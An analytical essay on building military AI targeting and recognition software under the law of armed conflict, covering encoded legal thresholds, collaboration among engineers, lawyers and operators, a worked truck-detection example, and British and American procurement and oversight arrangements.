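Klonowska describes a less orderly process. She argues that AI shifts what commanders consider reasonable and gives more authority to the people who design it. AI can make the standard of reasonableness more demanding. If software can forecast the deaths that a power cut will cause in a hospital, a commander will find it harder to claim they were unforeseeable. AI can also weaken the standard if commanders get used to acting on outputs that are often wrong.

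One doubt about these arguments is that a common practice becomes customary law only if states follow it because they believe the law requires it. The United States, for example, began reviewing the legality of weapons before Additional Protocol I existed, yet Buchan quotes its position that Article 36 does not reflect customary law. It could likewise say that a certainty threshold is a policy and not customary law. Practice can also affect how states interpret a treaty, but only if it shows that the parties agree on the interpretation. A secret threshold cannot show this, because other states do not know about it.

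Goussac and Liivoja add that legal reviews apply existing law within one state. The reviews do not create new obligations or give states a common understanding of existing ones, though experience from them can inform international talks. States may encode the same term differently. If one state's software requires a certainty of 0.9 and another's requires 0.99, each state's position becomes more precise, but the law remains as unsettled as before. If both use 0.95 only because it was the supplier's default, the match is not evidence of what either state thinks the law requires.

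Encoded readings can still change how armies behave long before they change the law, if they ever do. Vestner's larger claim is a forecast, which would gain support if courts or military manuals began to adopt figures from software as statements of the law. Until then, a military can reduce the risk of confusion by recording why it chose each setting. A note beside 0.95 could state whether the figure is its lawyers' reading of the law, a cautious policy or a default that nobody has reviewed.

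## Must engineers, military lawyers and operators work together throughout?

A note explaining why the software requires a certainty of 0.95 is useful only if someone noticed, when an engineer typed the number, that it answered a legal question. The argument for keeping engineers, military lawyers and operators together throughout a system's life has three premises:

1. Some design choices settle legal questions.
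2. No single profession can recognise all of those choices.
3. The choices keep coming up after delivery.

If all three are true, a defence ministry cannot give a supplier a list of requirements at the start and count on getting a lawful system.

### How strong are the premises?

The first premise is true of targeting software, where, as Vestner points out, engineers have to turn the law's qualitative judgements into quantities, but not of everything a military buys. Sari and Evans think software that schedules vehicle maintenance is unlikely to engage any rule of the law of armed conflict, while software that collects prisoners' personal data almost certainly will. An engineer's choice also settles less if users can see and change it. If a headquarters can adjust a threshold and knows how many errors each setting produces, it does not have to accept the engineer's default.

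Even the choice of technique can have legal consequences. Hughes, a legal researcher, argues that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, makes it harder for operators, commanders and weapons reviewers to carry out their legal duties. He concludes that fully autonomous weapons should not use it to recognise targets unless engineers can make it explainable and able to take context into account.

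An example shows why the second premise is plausible. Suppose software is meant to spare ambulances by looking for red crosses in a drone's video. Each pixel covers 20 centimetres of ground, and an army paints a cross one metre wide on the roof of each ambulance. An engineer knows that the cross will be five pixels wide, which may be too few for the software to recognise. A lawyer knows that an ambulance keeps its protection even if nobody can see the cross. An operator knows that the drone cannot fly lower because of anti-aircraft fire. Only someone who knows all three facts can see that the software will not reliably spare ambulances.

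They could exchange these facts in writing, but people tend to leave out a fact if they don't know why it matters. The engineer would probably mention the pixel size to a lawyer only if he knew that ambulances were a legal problem. Developers may also know little about the work they are trying to support. Alex Heit, whose company VISIMO was developing a targeting tool, told Federal News Network that its staff were experts in software but not in how people make wartime decisions.

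The third premise supports bringing people back when something changes, but not keeping them together throughout. *The UK's AI Principles*, guidance for British defence projects, advises developers to consult lawyers at the start and again when new risks or significant changes arise. If software never changes and has one use in stable conditions, there would seldom be a reason to bring people back.

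A written specification is enough when the legal question already has an answer and the supplier can test whether the product meets it. A ministry could require software to record the time of each strike, the version in use and the name of the officer who approved it. An engineer can build that without consulting a lawyer. But a supplier can't meet a requirement to "identify hostile vehicles" without deciding what "hostile" means.

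### What happened when teams added a lawyer

*Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) compared software teams with and without a legal expert. Fifteen teams turned part of American bankruptcy law into a web tool that tells people whether they can escape certain debts. Nine teams had one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. The law treats debts from fraud, family support and student loans separately, and courts do not disagree about this, so a correct tool had to give advice on each.

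Only one of the six mixed teams got this structure right, compared with one of the nine teams without a lawyer. There were too few teams to show a difference, since one more success among the computer scientists would have put them ahead. Several teams of computer scientists thought people could escape a fraud debt by enrolling in a university, and built that into their tools.

Several of the law students explained the law correctly, but much of what they knew did not reach their programming partners. Five of the six mixed teams relied on a short written specification, such as an outline or a flowchart. Some of these documents did not cover people with several kinds of debt, so the programmer had to guess. Programmers also treated the document as authoritative. When one law student noticed that the tool jumped to the wrong question, his partner replied that any problem must be in the questions,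 and they changed nothing. In half of the mixed teams, the law student did not help test the tool.

In the mixed team that succeeded, the law student read court decisions aloud, asked what each file in the program did, and eventually wrote his instructions in a form close to code. His partner asked questions about the law, and they kept checking that they understood each other.

Lawyers did make a difference to how teams handled the vaguer part of the law, which can excuse a student loan if repaying it would cause "undue hardship". All six mixed teams recognised that the phrase needed interpreting. None of the other nine did, and two of them copied a definition from disability law. But five of the mixed teams then made the courts' tests stricter than they are, to get clear rules for the computer. A military lawyer who wants to help an engineer might similarly reduce "feasible" to a short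 checklist.

The participants were mostly students who finished in about three hours, and Escher and colleagues warn against applying the results to large professional projects. The experiment directly compared development with and without lawyers, but it concerned civilian software, and nobody on the teams did bankruptcy work for a living. It does not support the idea that adding a lawyer is enough. The one successful pair suggests that teaching each other helps, but a single pair is weak evidence.

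### One recognition system from request to update

Suppose a brigade wants software that finds the enemy's supply trucks in drone video. The enemy's supply trucks and field ambulances use the same six-wheeled chassis.

The brigade first asks for software to "identify enemy supply trucks". The engineers explain that the camera can show a vehicle's type but not what it carries. The lawyer asks what happens after an alert, and the operators say that an analyst watches the video before anyone proposes an attack. They agree that an alert will mean only "six-wheeled truck of this type, at this place and time".

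The engineers propose two training labels, "truck" and "no truck". The lawyer asks for two more, one for ambulances and one for vehicles the labellers cannot classify. The operators point out that the ambulances have a large roof vent, so labellers can recognise many of them even when the cross is hidden.

The next decision is how sensitive the software should be. About 20 supply trucks use the road each day, and the engineers offer three settings:

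| Setting | Trucks found per day | False alarms per day | Total alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 19 | 200 | 219 |
| Middle threshold | 18 | 40 | 58 |
| High threshold | 15 | 8 | 23 |

The brigade has two analysts, who can each check 30 alerts a day, so the operators rule out the low threshold. The lawyer accepts the middle threshold only if an analyst checks every alert, and records that none of the three thresholds is acceptable if an alert goes straight to a weapon.

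In testing, the engineers measure errors separately for daylight, darkness and rain. The lawyer adds difficult cases, such as an ambulance in a convoy of supply trucks. The operators use the software for a whole night shift and discover that the box it draws around each truck hides the roof vent, so the engineers make its lines thinner.

Before the brigade uses the software, the lawyer turns the test results into conditions of use, including a maximum height for the drone. The engineers add a warning that appears when the drone flies above that height, and the operators check that crews can follow the conditions under fire. The commander then issues the conditions as an order.

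Three months later, the operators notice that the enemy has begun moving ammunition in civilian refrigerated lorries. They send 300 pictures, and within two days the engineers build a version that recognises these lorries almost perfectly. To the engineers, this is just one more type of vehicle. But 400 refrigerated lorries use the road each day and only five carry ammunition, so about 99 per cent of the new alerts would be for lorries carrying none. The lawyer objects that an alert would no longer mean the vehicle was military, and the operators add that nobody could check 400 more alerts a day. The team decides to flag only refrigerated lorries that have stopped at a known ammunition depot, which reduces the number to about a dozen a day, though an analyst still has to find out what each one is carrying.

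| Step | Without engineers | Without a military lawyer | Without operators | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The brigade asks for something the camera cannot show | Ambulances appear on the screen as "enemy" | Alerts leave out the time, so analysts cannot find the video | What an alert means and who acts on it |
| Labels | Near-identical pictures end up in both the training and test data | Ambulances enter the data as supply trucks | Labellers miss ambulances with hidden crosses | A dated labelling guide and a list of disagreements |
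| Threshold | Nobody knows what each setting misses | Someone later connects the alerts to a weapon | Analysts get 219 alerts and skip most of them | The setting, its error rates and the reason for it |
| Testing | A good average hides failures in rain | No test includes an ambulance in a convoy | Nobody notices that the box hides the vent | Results for each condition and version |
| First use | Crews fly higher than the team tested | The order does not require a check of every alert | The order sets limits that crews cannot follow | The commander's conditions of use |
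| Update | The new version gets worse at recognising the old trucks | A civilian vehicle enters as a routine change | The engineers hear about the lorries weeks late | What changed, why, and who approved it |

The team could have done most of this in half a dozen meetings, as long as the operators had someone to call when the enemy changed vehicles. Once the team had agreed on the labels and error rates, it could have given them to a supplier as a specification, but it would have left out refrigerated lorries because nobody had thought of them.

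### Britain's gap between companies and the law

Such a team is hardest to arrange when development begins outside government. In traditional British procurement, the Ministry of Defence identifies a need, writes requirements and invites bids. Sari and Evans describe a growing second route, in which companies build AI products with private money and then offer them to the ministry. Anduril, an American defence company, advertises that "we don't wait for our customers to tell us what they need". By the time a government lawyer sees such a product, engineers have probably chosen its labels and thresholds.

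The law of armed conflict binds the state and does not oblige these companies to design products that armies can use lawfully. A British company's staff can commit a crime by helping someone launch an attack that they know will be excessive, and ministers can refuse an export licence. But Sari and Evans note that these controls mostly concern how people use a system. A legal review under Article 36 may come late and may not cover decision-support software.

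Companies have a commercial reason to consider the law of war, since a law-abiding army should not buy something it cannot lawfully use. But most British AI companies are small, and many have no lawyer. Those that do mainly need one for contracts and intellectual property. Investors also want products quickly. Palantir, a large American supplier of data software, accepts that its customers' legal obligations should inform its products. Sari and Evans point out that this may be less than a promise of compliance.

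The Ministry of Defence's main directive on AI, Joint Service Publication 936 (*JSP 936 Part 1*, 2024), does little to fill the gap. Of the three paragraphs on law that Sari and Evans counted in it, one affirms that the ministry seeks to obey the law. Another requires projects to get legal advice at the start and at relevant later stages, and leaves companies to get their own. The last requires the ministry to tell the relevant people about any controls that keep a system's use lawful.

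The directive already requires repeated legal advice, and it covers object recognition software from before the concept stage until disposal. But it does not specify how certain such software must be, or how the software should treat ambulances. A supplier's own lawyer cannot settle these questions, because only the state can decide how it interprets its obligations. The ministry is more specific about ethics. Every team that develops or uses AI must carry out an ethics risk assessment, according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024).

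Counting paragraphs is a crude test, since one paragraph could refer readers to a detailed legal manual. But in June 2026, Sari and Evans reported that the ministry was still revising its manual on the law of armed conflict and had not published the legal section of the directive's accompanying handbook. The ministry requires its own organisations to appoint senior officers for responsible AI but, according to the law firm Burges Salmon, does not expect suppliers to do so.

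Some parts of the ministry already involve lawyers early. The Army Artificial Intelligence Centre includes them when it checks AI projects, and the legal team that conducts Article 36 reviews tries to give guidance before a review begins. But that team is overstretched and has no mandate to advise companies new to defence, which probably need the most help. Sari and Evans want the ministry to decide what the law requires for particular uses, tell companies what it decides, and give the team the staff and authority to advise them. Otherwise, they warn, the ministry may have to choose between an expensive redesign and using a system that may break the law. They give no example of a British system where this has happened.

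Suppliers may also set limits. In 2026, the American AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon were in a dispute over restrictions on the military use of Anthropic's models. Bechrakis reports in *Code of War* that a federal judge blocked the Pentagon on 26 March from labelling the company a "supply chain risk". Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence* uses a fictional case to show how a supplier's limits could conflict with operational needs in Britain. A brigade should find out about such limits when it writes its requirements, before it depends on the software.

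### Arrangements elsewhere

In the United States, military lawyers review weapons without lawyers from other departments. Deeks, in *Will Autonomy in U.S. Military Operations Centralize Legal Decision-making?* (Lieber Institute, 2020), points out that the State and Justice Departments also interpret the law of armed conflict, so they may want a say in software that encodes it. Australia's guide, which includes legal reviews during service, fits the third premise best, but a reviewer judges a design and may have had no part in choosing its labels. Researchers at TNO in the Netherlands proposed a feedback process that would also continue throughout a system's life.

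*Three Rules for AI Integration* is a first-hand account of working on CamoGPT at the US Army's AI Integration Center. CamoGPT began as one soldier's side project and grew to tens of thousands of daily users. The paper's three rules are to design for junior soldiers, to release a minimal product and improve it with the data it collects, and to adapt existing technology. CamoGPT is good evidence that developers in uniform can make something soldiers want to use. But releasing an unfinished product is much safer for software that drafts memos than for software that finds targets, and none of the three rules concerns the law.

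### Cost, scarce lawyers and independence

Working together throughout takes time and money. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) note that "Responsible AI is not free", because training, skills and technical checks all need budgets. Sari and Evans reply that problems cost more to fix when people discover them late. Early advice therefore saves money only if it prevents such problems often enough. Suppose a lawyer spends one day a week on a project for 45 weeks, a late redesign would take 300 working days, and a day of each person's time costs the same. Leaving aside the people whom a badly designed system might kill, the lawyer's work pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a redesign by more than 15 percentage points. That seems likely for software that recommends targets and unlikely for software that orders spare parts.

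There may not be enough lawyers who can do this work. A guide in The JAG Reporter, a journal for US Air Force lawyers, predicts that AI will place new demands on them. Deeks, writing for the Lieber Institute in 2022, expected steep learning curves for everyone, with lawyers studying the limits of algorithms and programmers studying the basics of the law. But a lawyer can ask what an alert means, or whether the test data includes ambulances, without knowing how to write code. A ministry can save lawyers' time by assigning them only to software that affects attacks, detention or protected people. It can also reuse their answers, for example when another brigade buys a truck detector.

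Lawyers who help to design a system may also lose their independence. A lawyer who has spent two years on the truck software may be reluctant to conclude that it is unlawful, or may overlook a fault in the labelling guide because she wrote it. The usual remedy is to have one lawyer advise the team and another, who reports to someone else, conduct the legal review. But that requires more lawyers, which makes the shortage worse. Sari and Evans's proposal risks this loss of independence, because the team they want to advise companies also reviews weapons. At a minimum, the person who advised a company should not review its product.

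### Who decides, and where?

Working together can also blur responsibility. If an engineer, a lawyer and an operator all agreed to a threshold that proved too low, each may say he relied on the others. The British directive addresses this by making named people responsible for particular matters, such as whether the training data is correct. In the truck example, the chief engineer could answer for the test results, the lawyer for the legal advice and the commander for the conditions of use. The record should include any disagreement, so that an investigator can see whether the commander knew about it. Sari and Evans add that commanders may rely on experts' work rather than test systems themselves, but this does not relieve them of their own legal duties.

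Deeks also worries that building the law into software may move decisions from the field to Washington, although American doctrine tells commanders to delegate wherever possible. At present, officials in Washington may agree on which body of law applies, while officers and lawyers in the field usually decide which facts matter in a particular strike or detention. If developers write those facts into software beforehand, other departments have time to claim a role. This happened with new or controversial matters under President Obama, when agencies needed approval from several parts of the government for cyber operations, and lawyers from several departments helped decide which prisoners to keep at Guantánamo Bay.

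Deeks suggests that agreement between departments could give the armed forces more confidence in the software and help diplomats explain it to allies. But Deeks also recognises that the departments may fail to agree, and that the military may not want to replace a flexible standard with fixed rules in code. A sensible compromise would let commanders in the field make the software more restrictive without approval, but require headquarters to approve any new kind of target before the software can flag it. The brigade could then immediately stop using its truck-flagging software near a hospital, but would need permission to have it flag refrigerated lorries as well.

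Some centralisation may happen anyway because commanders will have less time to consult lawyers during operations. General Mike Murray, who then led the US Army's Futures Command, recalled that a lawyer was one of the key people around the map board and "always got a say", as Breaking Defense (2021) reported. He expected such discussions to become rare. Holding them during development would preserve some of their value, but the participants would not know the specific target, as those around the map board did. A lawyer advising the truck team a year before an operation can insist on a label for ambulances, but cannot know whether a truck the system detects will be parked outside a clinic.
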